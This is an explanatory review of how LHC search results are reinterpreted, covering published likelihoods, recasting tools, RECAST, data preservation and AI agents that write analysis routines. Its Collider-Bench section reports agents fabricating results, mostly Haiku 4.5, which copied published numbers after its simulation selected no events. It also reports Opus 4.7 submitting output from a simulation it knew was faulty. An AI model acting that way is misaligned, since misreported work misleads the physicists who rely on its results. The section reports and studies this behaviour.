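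*A SModelS interface for pyhf likelihoods* (Alguero, Kraml and Waltenberger, 2020) measures how well this works by trying to reproduce the official limits of three ATLAS searches. It uses SModelS, a program that compares theories with published results for simplified models. For staus, the partners of tau leptons, the single best region gave a limit about 50 GeV too strong along half of the boundary. Its limit for bottom squarks was 50 to 100 GeV too weak, and in the third search its limit was too weak almost everywhere. With the full models, all three limits agreed well with ATLAS. The single best region is therefore not a reliably cautious fallback. One reason it can exclude too much, according to Lara and Rolbiecki, is that the published background for a region often comes from a fit to the data, which has already reduced its uncertainty.

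A simplified likelihood is a compromise. The version that CMS developed replaces the many sources of background error with a single unknown shift θ_i in each bin:

$$L(\mu, \theta) = \prod_i \mathrm{Pois}(n_i \mid \mu s_i + b_i + \theta_i)\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^{T} V^{-1}\theta\right)$$

In bin i, n_i is the observed count, s_i is the number of events the new theory predicts, and b_i is the expected background. The experiment only has to publish its counts and V, the covariance matrix of the shifts. Where ATLAS has not released a full model, outsiders can build a cruder version from an ordinary table. This version merges all backgrounds and uses one nuisance parameter that moves every bin together.

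The simplified version is attractive because it is fast. Lara and Rolbiecki calculated a complete set of limits for one moderately complex ATLAS search. On ordinary processors, the full model took between five and twelve minutes with one of the faster numerical libraries, and two and a half hours or more with pyhf's default library. The simplified version took 16 seconds with the fast library. This difference matters when testing thousands of parameter combinations. But Lara and Rolbiecki advise checking the result against the full model, because an earlier study of Higgs bosons decaying to invisible particles found that the simplified version could exclude far too much.

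The CMS formula also assumes that errors are symmetric, but many are not. *The Simplified Likelihood Framework* (2018) adds a term for skewed errors, which requires just one more number per bin. Uptake was slow. *SModelS v2.3* (2023) describes SModelS as the first reinterpretation tool to use the method.

| What the experiment publishes | What an outsider can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
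| Limit on extra events in each region | Test any theory in one region at a time | Combining regions |
| Simplified likelihood | Combine the regions of a search, quickly | Replacing one background, or matching individual errors with those of another search |
| Full statistical model with data | Combine regions and searches, update backgrounds and calibrations, simulate new datasets | Changing the event selection or the bins |

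*Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml et al., 2021) distinguishes the full model from the likelihood, in which the observed data are already fixed. With the full model, an outsider can simulate datasets and see how often chance alone would produce a result like the real one. By default, pyhf uses faster formulas that are approximations for large samples, so simulation may be necessary in a region with only a few events.

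The difference also matters for combinations. Suppose A and B belonged to separate searches, and each had published only its profile likelihood, a curve that depends on μ alone. The curve for A is calculated with the calibration off by 1.2 standard deviations, and the curve for B with the calibration exactly right. Multiplying the curves keeps both assumptions, so the answer stays at 1.3 standard deviations. ATLAS's 2013 Higgs results had this limitation. Cranmer and colleagues used the published profile likelihoods to reproduce the limits from each type of Higgs decay accurately, but could not reproduce the combined limit. If searches instead publish likelihoods with the nuisance parameters still in them, the opposite mistake is possible, because each likelihood includes the constraint on the calibration and a careless combination counts it twice.

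### How the practice spread

At a CERN workshop on confidence limits in 2000, before the LHC started running, participants broadly agreed that particle physicists should publish their likelihood functions. ATLAS and CMS later exchanged full models for their joint Higgs measurements but did not release them.

The 2019 bottom-squark model was the first full statistical model that any LHC experiment published, and the model for the stau search soon followed. In CERN's *New open release allows theorists to explore LHC data*, the ATLAS physicist Giordon Stark says a theorist's first question about a new idea is likely to be whether the LHC has already excluded it, and that "until now, there was no easy way to answer this". ATLAS had published 8 models by mid-2021 and 23 by mid-2022.

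Butterworth and colleagues found 41 full models on HEPData or the ATLAS website in early 2025. Nearly all came from two areas of physics, with 16 from searches for supersymmetry and 21 from studies of the top quark. Public recasting tools had incorporated 14 of the 16 supersymmetry models, so others do use this material when experiments release it. But HEPData had around 2,000 records from the LHC experiments at the time, so perhaps only one in fifty came with a full model.

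CMS has since released the statistical model behind its 2012 observation of the Higgs boson, along with Combine, the software it uses to build such models, and plans to release full models systematically. Combine can express kinds of model that HistFactory cannot, but a model with custom components is usable only as long as the code for those components still runs. HistFactory has a fixed set of building blocks with written definitions, so anyone can reimplement them. Physicists are now developing a common file format, the HEP Statistics Serialization Standard (HS3), so that different programs can exchange models. Butterworth and colleagues expect it to make reuse easier.

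Some experiments outside the LHC have released comparable material. XENON1T, an underground dark matter detector in Italy, published its data, background estimates and detector response for one analysis. Its limits depend on the assumed speed at which dark matter can escape from the Milky Way. Cranmer and colleagues recalculated them for different escape speeds and combined them with limits from another detector, CRESST-III. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026) applies a similar approach to a rare B meson decay measured by Belle II in Japan.

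### What global fits gain

A global fit tests a theory against many measurements at once, and errors in the statistical treatment can accumulate. Cranmer and colleagues compared two fits to Higgs data from the LHC's first run, both testing for small departures from the Standard Model. The first fit used the official ATLAS and CMS combination with its correlations. The second used the two experiments' separate publications, which required assuming that their errors were unrelated. The second fit gave weaker constraints and different best-fit values.

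Using only the best region of each search also makes the likelihood jump whenever a change in the theory's parameters changes which region is best. Since simulated signal counts are noisy, two similar parameter choices may be assigned different regions by chance. A fit that maximizes the likelihood tends to select parameters where noise happened to raise it, which biases the result. Physicists can suppress this effect by simulating far more events, but then they can explore fewer theories.

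Physicists have developed SFitter, a program for global fits, for more than 20 years. One of its analyses uses measurements of top quarks to constrain 22 parameters, each standing for a possible effect of unknown heavy particles. Adding a new measurement takes months. *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (Diefenbacher, Plehn and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about AI agents that help with this work, calls the lack of detailed information a bottleneck and reverse-engineering an analysis extremely time-consuming. With the likelihoods that ATLAS and CMS have begun to provide, the SFitter team can reproduce the published results to within the width of the lines in the figures.

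That checks the input to the fit, but it does not prove that the combined result is right, because combining measurements still requires assumptions about which errors they share. In its standard treatment, SFitter treats all systematic errors of the same type as almost fully correlated between measurements, with a coefficient of 0.99 rather than 1, which could make the matrix impossible to invert. A full model at least lets the fitters see the individual errors and try other assumptions.

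### Misuse and complexity

According to Cranmer and colleagues, the collaborations had not released their joint Higgs models because of habit, the belief that people who had not worked on the analyses would find the models too hard to use, and the computing power the models need. They take these concerns seriously but argue that none of them justifies withholding the files. Tools can improve later, but the people who understand an analysis move on, and information that nobody saved at the time may be lost. Outsiders will reinterpret the results anyway, and without the model they have to rely on approximations that are harder to check.

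The worry about misuse is partly justified. A theory may predict extra events in the control regions that the experiment uses to estimate its backgrounds. If an outsider ignores this, the fit treats part of the signal as background. SModelS removed the control regions from the ATLAS models, which Alguero and colleagues judged to reduce accuracy only slightly. CheckMATE keeps them, but Lara and Rolbiecki had fully programmed them for only two of the six ATLAS searches with full models. For the other four, CheckMATE assumes that the signal in the control regions is negligible, which Lara and Rolbiecki acknowledge will not hold for every theory. Withholding the model would not prevent this mistake, however. Someone with only a table of backgrounds makes the same assumption and cannot correct it, whereas someone with the published model can simulate the signal in the control regions. Recasters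 can also catch many errors by first reproducing the official limit for the experiment's own signal, as both teams did.

A user can often reduce a model's complexity. *Signal region combination with full and simplified likelihoods in MadAnalysis 5* (2022) explains that the program `simplify` converts a full ATLAS model into one with a single nuisance parameter and a single merged background. A user can also train a neural network to approximate the likelihood. In one example from Cranmer and colleagues, a large fit to bottom-quark decays, the network was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the original likelihood and agreed with it very well out to three standard deviations. A user who has the full model can check such approximations against it.

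Parameter names are a harder problem. To combine two searches, an outsider has to know whether a jet calibration parameter in one model means the same thing as a similarly named parameter in the other. Cranmer and colleagues report that consistent naming is difficult even within a single experiment, and they want each model to come with an explanation of its parameters. They also note that the models usually treat the size of each systematic error as exactly known, although some sizes are closer to educated guesses. A published model includes those guesses, so an outsider who doubts one can change it and repeat the fit.

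## How do outsiders recast a search without the experiment's data?

To recast a search, an outsider only has to supply the number of events the new theory would add to each signal region. The observed counts and background estimates are already in the paper, and they stay valid as long as the selection criteria do not change. *RECAST* (Cranmer and Yavin, 2010) therefore stresses that recasting requires no access to the collision data. The hard part is estimating the selection efficiency, because only the experiment has the full simulation of its detector.

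Most outsiders approximate the detector with public software. Cranmer and Yavin proposed an alternative, also called RECAST, in which the outsider suggests a theory and the experiment runs its own analysis on it. (The owner of a closed AI model could take requests in a similar way.)

### Imitating the analysis

Outside physicists start a recast by simulating collisions that produce the new particles. A program such as MadGraph calculates how the colliding quarks and gluons create them, and another, often Pythia, adds the decays and jets. A fast simulation then imitates how the detector misses or mismeasures particles. Finally, the physicists apply the published selections and test the resulting event count against the published limit or statistical model.

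The experiments' detailed simulations use Geant4. In 2010, Cranmer and Yavin put the computing time for ATLAS at 2 to 15 minutes per event. Fast simulations skip most of this work. The public program Delphes simulates a much simplified detector. Other programs randomly drop particles and shift their measured properties, as Rivet does for searches.

Several public tools combine these steps with a library of already programmed searches. In mid-2020, according to Abdallah and colleagues, CheckMATE had 57 validated searches, ColliderBit had 38, MadAnalysis 5 had 34 and Rivet had about 30. CheckMATE also offered 23 searches that its developers had validated only partly, because the experiments had not published enough to check them against. CheckMATE and MadAnalysis 5 use Delphes, and MadAnalysis 5 also has a simpler simulation of its own. ColliderBit is part of GAMBIT, a program for global fits,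 and its developers designed it for speed because a fit has to test many parameter combinations.

SModelS recasts searches without simulating collisions. It splits a theory into simplified models and can compare them with its whole database of published results in a few seconds. But a complicated theory's events are divided among many simplified models, so the limits are often far too weak.

### Checking a recast against a known signal

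Recasters have no official result to compare with for a new theory, so they first try to reproduce the published cut-flow or limit for a signal that the paper tested.

Brooijmans, Buckley and colleagues (2020), in *Les Houches 2019*, describe a test of this kind for several tools at once. They chose a CMS search for two supersymmetric particles that decay into an invisible particle only 7.5 GeV lighter. Such decays leave little energy for the muons that the search requires, so the result is unusually sensitive to how a tool treats low-momentum particles. Every tool received the same 250,000 simulated collisions. The table gives the expected number of signal events left after some of the thirteen selections, starting from 172,004. (ADL is a language for writing down selections, which other programs then run.)

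| | Two muons, 5–30 GeV | Mass of muon pair 4–50 GeV | Missing momentum 125–200 GeV | Ratio of missing momentum to jet energy | No jets from bottom quarks | All selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 242.7 | 103.3 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| CheckMATE | 240.8 | 117.0 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Rivet | 249.1 | 128.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| ColliderBit | 245.8 | 122.8 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
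| ADL | 267.6 | 127.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| MadAnalysis 5 with Delphes | 264.9 | 124.5 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MadAnalysis 5, own simulation (jets) | 253.2 | 118.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| MadAnalysis 5, own simulation (constituents) | 225.7 | 106.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

In the last column, five of the seven versions are within about 20% of CMS's count. Of the other two, one is about 40% too low and the other about 40% too high. This is weak evidence, because a count of about 2 is based on only a handful of simulated collisions. The muon-pair column is based on many more events, and there the tools are 3% to 25% above CMS. Brooijmans and colleagues later learned that CMS had generated its events with a slightly different setting, but they expected this to have little effect.

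Errors in a recast can also cancel, leaving a final number that agrees with the experiment's. Rivet's final value matches CMS exactly, but its value was almost 50% too high before the selection on bottom-quark jets. That selection removed half of Rivet's events but only a fifth of CMS's. The three MadAnalysis 5 versions use the same selection code, so their differences probably come from the detector simulation and the way they reconstruct particles.

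Before making this table, Brooijmans and colleagues compared the tools and corrected some clear mistakes in how the tools applied the CMS selections. Someone who recasts a search alone has no such comparison, so their result could be further off.

In *Reduce, Reuse, Reinterpret*, Stark, Aristimuno Ots and Hance (2024) work through a complete recast of an ATLAS search for sleptons, the supersymmetric partners of particles such as electrons and muons. Their pipeline runs MadGraph, Pythia and Delphes, applies selection code supplied by ATLAS and fits the published statistical model with pyhf. With the standard Delphes settings, they could not reproduce the ATLAS limits for sleptons only slightly heavier than the invisible particle. The limits agreed well after they raised the electron and muon efficiencies to the top of ATLAS's published range, and to about 15% above the published values at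 the lowest momenta.

With these settings they tested a theory in which the slepton first decays into an intermediate particle. If that particle is just 1 GeV heavier than the invisible one, the old search excludes sleptons well above 200 GeV. The earlier agreement is a weaker test because they adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the known signal. But when the two masses are this close, the new signal closely resembles the known one, so the recast is fairly convincing in this case.

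Small physical differences can change a recast limit. Cranmer and Yavin had worked on a search in old data from ALEPH, a detector at LEP, for Higgs bosons that decay into tau leptons by way of two light particles. They ran other decays through the full simulation and found that 35% of the events with muons passed the selections but only 27% of those with electrons. ALEPH detected electrons and muons about equally well, but the electrons radiated photons that often fell outside the jets, and those events then failed a requirement on the total energy. Someone who assumed that electrons and muons would behave alike would have set too strong a limit for electrons.

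Machine learning makes outside recasts harder still. In 2020, Abdallah and colleagues wrote that nobody outside an experiment could reproduce a search that used machine learning to separate signal from background. ATLAS has since published trained neural networks for one supersymmetry search. In *Data and Analysis Preservation, Recasting, and Reinterpretation*, Bailey, Bierlich and colleagues (2022) complain that the input variables lack detailed documentation, and that it is unclear how to check whether a network responds correctly to particles from a fast simulation.

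### Asking the experiment to do it

In the 2010 design for RECAST, a public website lists searches and collects requests to recast them. A theorist chooses a search and submits simulated collisions in a standard format, with the predicted cross-section and reasons to think the search would be sensitive to the theory. The website, which has no access to the analysis and no authority over the result, passes the request to the collaboration. The collaboration runs the events through the full detector simulation, the reconstruction software and the original selections, then calculates a limit. If the collaboration approves the result, the website makes it available.

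Cranmer and Yavin deliberately kept the original search's selections fixed. DØ, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, had earlier built a system called Quaero that automatically produced a new analysis for each proposed signal. Cranmer and Yavin thought this could introduce backgrounds and systematic errors that nobody had studied. A fixed selection avoids this problem but is less sensitive than a search designed for the theory.

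Experiments at LEP had already done something similar by hand, calculating how well their Higgs searches would detect other kinds of decay. They could do this only because the analysis code still worked. Cranmer and Yavin said that by 2010 it would have been difficult or impossible to repeat the calculation for a new theory, and they concluded that RECAST would depend on archiving the code.

ATLAS archives its analyses in Docker containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. It records the commands to run, and their order, in a workflow language called yadage. *Extending RECAST for Truth-Level Reinterpretations* (2019) reports that ATLAS had recently begun to require this kind of preservation.

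REANA, a platform at CERN, runs the archived workflows on a computer cluster. It keeps each workflow in a queue until the cluster has enough free memory and is below its limit on simultaneous workflows. It then starts the containers, running independent steps in parallel. In *Scalable ATLAS pMSSM computational workflows using containerised REANA reusable analysis platform*, Donadoni, Feickert and colleagues (2024) adapted REANA for a study that needed about 5,000 workflows. A typical workflow took about 10 minutes without systematic uncertainties and about 10 hours with all of them. When they submitted 200 workflows every 10 minutes, a cluster with 448 processor cores fell behind, but one with 1,072 kept up comfortably.

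This is the last stage of a request. *Efficient Search for New Physics Using Active Learning in the ATLAS Experiment* (Bhatti, Cranmer and colleagues) describes the earlier stages. Physicists write configuration files for the new signal and test them on a small sample, and ATLAS experts review them. The physicists then need approval to use the worldwide computing grid to generate the collisions, simulate the detector and reconstruct the events.

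### A search for displaced jets

*Reinterpretation of the ATLAS Search for Displaced Hadronic Jets* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) applied RECAST to a search that outsiders could hardly have imitated. The original analysis looked for long-lived neutral particles that decay deep inside the detector, mostly in the hadronic calorimeter, which measures the energy of jets. Such decays produce unusually narrow jets, typically without tracks. The analysis identified these jets with several machine-learning algorithms that used detector-level quantities, some of which have no clear particle-level equivalent.

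The archived workflow has nine steps. One extracts the necessary information from simulated signal events. The other eight form two parallel chains, one for lower energies and one for higher energies. Each chain selects events, evaluates systematic errors, extends the result to other particle lifetimes and sets a limit. The observed counts are already written into the workflow, so outsiders only have to run simulated signal events through it. ATLAS first ran five signals from the original paper and reproduced the published limits to within 0.15 standard deviations.

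The recast then tested three theories that the original paper had not covered. The original search had found 10 events at higher energies, where 8.5 were expected from background, and 7 at lower energies, where 5.3 were expected. Neither excess was significant, so ATLAS could set new limits. One theory was a form of supersymmetry in which gluinos, the partners of gluons, decay into long-lived particles. The recast improved on limits from another ATLAS search and extended them to shorter lifetimes. For another theory, with a new 800 GeV boson, it constrained particles that travel from tenths of a millimetre to tens of metres before decaying.

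Outsiders now have some means of recasting this kind of search. Corpe, Chehab and Goudelis (2024) validated material for recasting a later ATLAS search for displaced jets, which used a larger dataset, in *Notes on recasting the “ATLAS-EXOT-2019-23” search*.

### Quick estimates first

ATLAS also approximates its own analyses when the full version would take too long. *RECAST framework reinterpretation of an ATLAS Dark Matter Search* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) tested a theory with a "dark Higgs" boson and, for one choice of the dark matter particle's mass, excluded mediator particles up to 3.2 TeV. Bhatti and colleagues later explored four parameters of this theory. They made 5,000 quick estimates with SimpleAnalysis, ATLAS's simplified version of its selections and detector response, whose efficiency differed from the full analysis's by up to 20%. Then, over four rounds of about a week each,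 they used a statistical model to choose parameter values near the boundary between excluded and allowed, and ran about 800 of these through RECAST.

A larger study, *ATLAS Run 2 searches for electroweak production of supersymmetric particles* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024), sorted its cases in a similar way when it compared eight searches with about 21,000 variants of a 19-parameter supersymmetric theory. It accepted the quick answer if the expected CLs was below 0.001 in at least one search or above 0.1 in all of them. These cutoffs leave a margin for error on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the 5 to 10% of variants in between needed the full detector simulation and RECAST. In one of the study's two sets of variants, the searches excluded nearly all of those with a dark matter particle lighter than 100 GeV.

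### Accuracy, control and trust

| | Public tools | RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Depends on the signal; final counts within about 40% of CMS in the 2019 comparison | Within 0.15 standard deviations of the original limits for displaced jets |
| Speed | Fast enough to scan many parameter values | About a week for a round of 200 in the dark Higgs study |
| Who decides on publication | The outsider | The collaboration |
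| What the outsider takes on trust | Published counts, efficiencies and selection details | The entire calculation after the signal is submitted |

According to *Searching for long-lived particles beyond the Standard Model*, a collaboration's approval can put a RECAST result on an equal footing with the original publication. But an outsider cannot inspect the whole calculation. Bailey and colleagues note that collaborations regard the ability to simulate their detectors in detail as strategically sensitive. Rerunning the original code would also repeat any mistake in it, which someone who programs the selections independently might notice.

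Independent recasters have found mistakes in the code that experiments publish to help them. Abdallah and colleagues report significant errors in several examples of selection code released with ATLAS searches. The analysts had not used this code for the search itself, so they had not noticed the errors.

### Did RECAST become a public service?

*Yadage and Packtivity* (2017) describes a prototype with a web interface where outsiders could suggest theories and a control page, behind a CERN login, where operators could start an archived analysis. The experiment could decline suggestions.

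ATLAS adopted the archiving, but public requests for recasts did not become common. In 2020 Abdallah and colleagues wrote that the prospective users were, for the time being, the experiments themselves. They recommended releasing the containers, perhaps after an embargo, and marking the relevant searches on HEPData so that theorists could propose recasts. In 2022 Bailey and colleagues reported that ATLAS still chose most of the candidates internally and described a public portal as desirable for the future. CMS did not systematically archive its analysis code.

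Recent talks suggest that this division persists. In slides from November, Guo (2025) lists RECAST and REANA for ATLAS's own scans of supersymmetric theories, and Rivet, GAMBIT and SModelS for scans outside the collaboration. Procter (2025), in *ATLAS and BSM reinterpretation*, describes outsiders working with simplified versions of the analyses and says ATLAS "sometimes" makes this easier. RECAST has mostly served the collaboration that built it, and a theorist outside ATLAS still normally has to use the public tools.

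## How much is preserved, and can AI agents fill the gaps?

A public tool can recast an analysis only after someone has programmed that analysis into it, and nobody has done this for most LHC results. Pilkington's figure of 39% for the share of measurements with a public routine comes from a tally kept by Rivet's developers, as of June 2026. It excludes searches and heavy-ion collisions. Among the LHC experiments, ATLAS had the highest share at 49%, and ALICE, which specialises in heavy ions, had the lowest at 16%. The older experiments at the Tevatron and HERA, which ran before Rivet became the standard, reached only about 10%. The developers have given 230 of the missing routines high priority because the measurements contain unique information.

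The proportion is lower if searches count too. In March 2025 Butterworth and colleagues looked on HEPData for records with code in Rivet, MadAnalysis 5 or CheckMATE. They found 479 from the four main LHC experiments (245 from ATLAS, 142 from CMS, 48 from LHCb and 44 from ALICE), just over 22% of those experiments' records. HEPData's search tool could not find ATLAS's SimpleAnalysis code, which covers 56 searches. Even if none of these were already counted, adding them would raise the figure only to about 25%. Many LHC papers have no HEPData record, so the share of all LHC papers with such code is smaller still.

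The collaborations have the same problem internally. According to Butterworth and colleagues, ATLAS and CMS can no longer reproduce several of their searches from the LHC's first run, which ended in 2013, and even some from the second, which ended in 2018. The experiments still have the collision data, but not everything they would need to repeat the analysis, so they have to leave these searches out when they reinterpret their own results.

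### Why the material goes missing

Doctoral students and postdocs usually do most of the work on an analysis. Once the paper is out, they move to another topic or job, and some leave physics. Files disappear, and nobody remembers why the team made a particular choice. Butterworth and colleagues therefore argue that preservation has to happen during the analysis.

Analysts have little incentive to do it then. Outsiders get most of the benefit from a Rivet routine, while the person who writes it gives up time that could go into the next paper. Pilkington suggests that coverage is low partly because analysts feel this work earns too little recognition. The RAMP seminar series lets people who prepare reusable material present it, but Butterworth and colleagues think much more is necessary, including career paths for specialists. They also suggest making HEPData submission a standard part of publishing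 a paper.

Some collaborations restrict the release of simulated events, analysis code or detector calibrations, so analysts who want to share them may not be allowed to. The preservation that does happen depends on what Butterworth and colleagues call "the goodwill of a relatively small number of dedicated individuals". Support is thin, and HEPData, for example, has a staff of two.

### Recommendations since 2012

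Physicists recognised the problem early in the LHC's life. In *Searches for New Physics*, Kraml, Allanach and colleagues (2012) published recommendations from a workshop at Les Houches, with input from ATLAS and CMS. Their main principle was that outsiders should be able to use and reinterpret a result without taking up collaboration members' time. They called some steps "crucial", to be taken immediately by the experiments, and others "desirable", because they would need major effort and more time.

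| Recommendation in 2012 | Priority then | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous definitions of particles, selections and variables | Crucial | Papers still leave some out |
| Detector efficiencies in electronic form | Crucial | Uneven, in many formats |
| Common platform for analysis information and code | Desirable | HEPData links to code for about 22% of LHC records |
| Public fast simulation of the detectors | Desirable | Delphes and other programs in wide use |
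| Full likelihood in digital form | Desirable | 41 full models |

Most of the progress has been on the difficult items, where a few enthusiasts could build a tool for everybody. Writing clear definitions needs no new technology, but each team has to do it for every analysis.

The LHC Reinterpretation Forum, which brings together theorists, tool developers and members of the experiments, has held workshops since 2016. It produced the 2020 recommendations by Abdallah and colleagues. In 2025 it made a submission to the European Strategy for Particle Physics, the process in which European physicists agree on their priorities. Two of the submission's three editors, Sabine Kraml and Harrison Prosper, had also edited the 2012 recommendations, when they wanted to avoid burdening the analysts. The 2025 submission calls the situation "dire" and asks for money and staff because preserving results in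 a useful form "does not come for free".

### Do reusable papers get more citations?

The submission also appeals to self-interest. Butterworth and colleagues compared the median number of citations, excluding self-citations, of ATLAS and CMS papers from 2016 onwards. For papers published through 2022, the median was 22% higher if someone had programmed the paper's selections in CheckMATE, MadAnalysis 5, Rivet or SModelS. The difference was 62% when the comparison included papers from 2023 and 2024. For searches alone, the differences were 40% and 90%.

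This does not show that releasing reusable material causes the extra citations. Developers of recasting tools choose which searches to program, and they have good reason to choose searches that test popular theories and would attract citations anyway. A well-staffed team may also produce both a better paper and better supporting material. The big jump when two more years are included is another reason for caution, because developers have had less time to program the newest searches and may have started with the ones in greatest demand. Butterworth and colleagues call the comparison only a first indication. A stronger test would track citations to similar papers before and after their code became available.

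Some of the effect is probably real, because a physicist who recasts a search will normally cite it. But an ATLAS paper has thousands of authors, so a few more citations are a weak reward for the student who spent weeks on the routine.

### AgentRivet: writing the missing routines

If analysts lack the time, language models might do the work. AgentRivet, which Pilkington describes, turns a paper into a Rivet routine by giving a language model four roles in turn. The Analyst extracts the definitions from the paper, and the Coder writes the routine. A Code Reviewer looks for programming errors, which the Coder must fix. A Physics Reviewer compares the code with the Analyst's summary, but the Coder may reject its advice. The cycle repeats, up to a set limit, until the reviewers find no major problems. AgentRivet saves every intermediate document so that a physicist can trace a mistake to its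 source.

The AgentRivet team tested it on two measurements that had no public routine at the time: a CMS study of how particles are distributed inside jets, and an ATLAS study of W bosons produced together with a photon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote three routines for each paper, 18 in total. The team corrected errors that stopped a routine from compiling but did not correct mistakes in the physics.

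The nine CMS routines all compiled, and they applied the selections almost exactly as the paper describes. All nine calculated the jet mass correctly, and eight also calculated thrust and broadening correctly. But all nine got the fourth variable wrong, a rough measure of how close an event comes to having a third jet. The paper gives a formula for it and adds an ambiguous remark about merging particles beforehand, which the models interpreted differently from run to run. The paper also divides its distributions by the number of events without saying exactly which events count. GPT-5.5 counted those within the range of the plot, and Claude counted all that passed the selection.

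The ATLAS paper was harder. A W boson can decay into a charged lepton and a neutrino, and the detector cannot measure the neutrino's momentum along the beam. Physicists can calculate it from the known mass of the W, but the equation has two solutions, and the paper says to choose one at random. One GPT-5.5 run used both, which doubled the result. One Claude run applied the W mass to the lepton, neutrino and photon together instead of just the lepton and neutrino, probably because a sentence in the paper mentions both combinations. Gemini did not attempt these variables. Its Analyst had noted only that they were defined "in a special reference frame", although the paper explains which one.

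The ATLAS paper also has results that depend on a neural network, and nobody can calculate them without the network's files. The Physics Reviewer kept telling the Coder to include these results anyway, and the Coder correctly refused.

ATLAS released its own routine while the AgentRivet paper was under review, which made a direct comparison possible. For the photon's transverse momentum, the AgentRivet routines agreed with the ATLAS routine to within 5%. For a two-dimensional distribution of angles, two GPT-5.5 runs and two Claude runs agreed reasonably well with each other, but all four gave values that were too low by a factor of four. The models had numbered the two-dimensional bins in sequence, so Rivet divided by the spacing of those numbers instead of by each bin's area.

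This weakens one of the remedies Pilkington proposes, running several models and discarding routines that disagree. In this case, that would have caught the doubled result and the misapplied W mass but not the error that four runs shared. A better check would be to compare the models' output with a published prediction from the same event generator, if the experiment has provided one.

Pilkington attributes most of the physics errors to ambiguities in the papers, but the models also made their own mistakes, including the misunderstood bins and Gemini's missing variables. Each routine cost between $1.20 and $2.20, so drafting all 230 high-priority routines would cost about $500 at most, far less than having physicists check them.

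### Collider-Bench: recasting a search alone

In Collider-Bench, agents try to reproduce the signal counts of published CMS searches. They must also simulate the detector and predict the total number of events. Faroughy and colleagues took the ten tasks from four searches and tested six models: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek-V4. The error measure d is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for an answer of zero events in every bin.

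For comparison, a physicist worked through the tasks with Opus 4.7. The model wrote most of the code, while the physicist decided what to do next, checked whether the results were plausible and settled questions such as which cross-section to use. The worst supervised result, an error of 0.33, was the pass mark. Without the physicist, Opus 4.7 had an average error below the pass mark on only two of the ten tasks, GPT-5.5 on three, Sonnet 4.6 on one and the other models on none.

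The table gives the average errors of the two strongest models, with the range where a search supplied several tasks. For the last two columns, Faroughy and colleagues rescaled the predicted and reference counts to the same total, so only the shape of the distribution affects the error.

| CMS search | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7, shape only | GPT-5.5, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
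| Two leptons and jets | 1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Photons | 2 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.13–0.28 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.02 |
| Photons with energetic jets | 4 | 0.64–11.3 | 0.45–0.79 | 0.04–0.44 | 0.08–0.37 |
| One lepton, top squarks | 3 | 0.28–0.50 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.18–0.40 | 0.27–0.68 |

Much of the error came from getting the total number of events wrong. In the task with an error of 11.3, Opus 4.7 got the shape almost exactly right but predicted about 12 times too many events on average. In several runs, agents calculated a cross-section for the wrong process or particle mass, or calculated a rate but did not apply it to the final counts. Missing information does not explain these mistakes, since the agents knew the size of the dataset and had a program for calculating cross-sections.

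The physicist had an advantage, however, because the supervised runs included a comparison with the reference counts. The physicist could therefore ask whether a discrepancy came from the detector simulation or from a mistake in the code. The agents working alone never saw those counts. They also stopped early, with Opus 4.7 using an average of 40 minutes of the two and a half hours allowed and GPT-5.5 using 34.

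When Faroughy and colleagues removed Delphes, the fast detector simulation, GPT-5.5 wrote a simple substitute. The model did about as well as before on several tasks, but its results for the search with photons and energetic jets were clearly worse. The benchmark leaves out searches that depend too heavily on a collaboration's private software, where this problem would be more serious.

Some agents invented results. The language model that checked the logs flagged 6% of 364 runs for fabrication, most of them by Haiku 4.5. In some of these runs, the agent's simulation had selected no events, so the agent used the published numbers instead. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 almost always submitted results from real simulations, but those results could still be wrong. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the error. The new simulation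 did not finish in time, so Opus 4.7 submitted numbers from the faulty one.

### SFitter agents: a physicist at every step

Diefenbacher and colleagues use their SFitter agents to assist physicists, rather than replace them, in the slow work of adding new measurements to the SFitter global fit. A dozen specialised agents extract the data, estimate the uncertainties and prepare the fit. About forty others, called MadAgents, advise on the simulation program MadGraph. The MadAgents have to check every claim about MadGraph against the installed program, because the documentation or the language model's memory could be wrong.

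In the demonstration, the agents proposed using an ATLAS measurement of top-quark pairs produced with a Z boson. They took the selections from the paper, ran the simulation and reproduced ATLAS's plots. The physicist decided which of 17 distributions to use, whether to use their absolute size or only their shape, and how precisely to simulate the effects of new physics. Adding one of the distributions tightened the limits on three of the fit's 22 parameters by 34% to 42%.

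Diefenbacher and colleagues worry most about settings that produce no error message but simulate the wrong physics. For example, MadGraph does not normally apply its selection cuts to the products of a decay, and the code responsible is hard to find. They asked Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, five questions with traps of this kind, ten times each. It was correct in 11 of the 50 attempts on its own, 24 with the MadAgents system, and 27 after the system had studied MadGraph in advance and learned from earlier mistakes. A stronger model would probably do better, but no version got any question right all ten times, which supports having a physicist check each step.

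### What better models can and cannot fix

AgentRivet and Collider-Bench used models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. These problems have definite answers that an agent can calculate from the question. Similarly, the information needed to avoid the normalisation errors in Collider-Bench is available, so newer models should make fewer of them.

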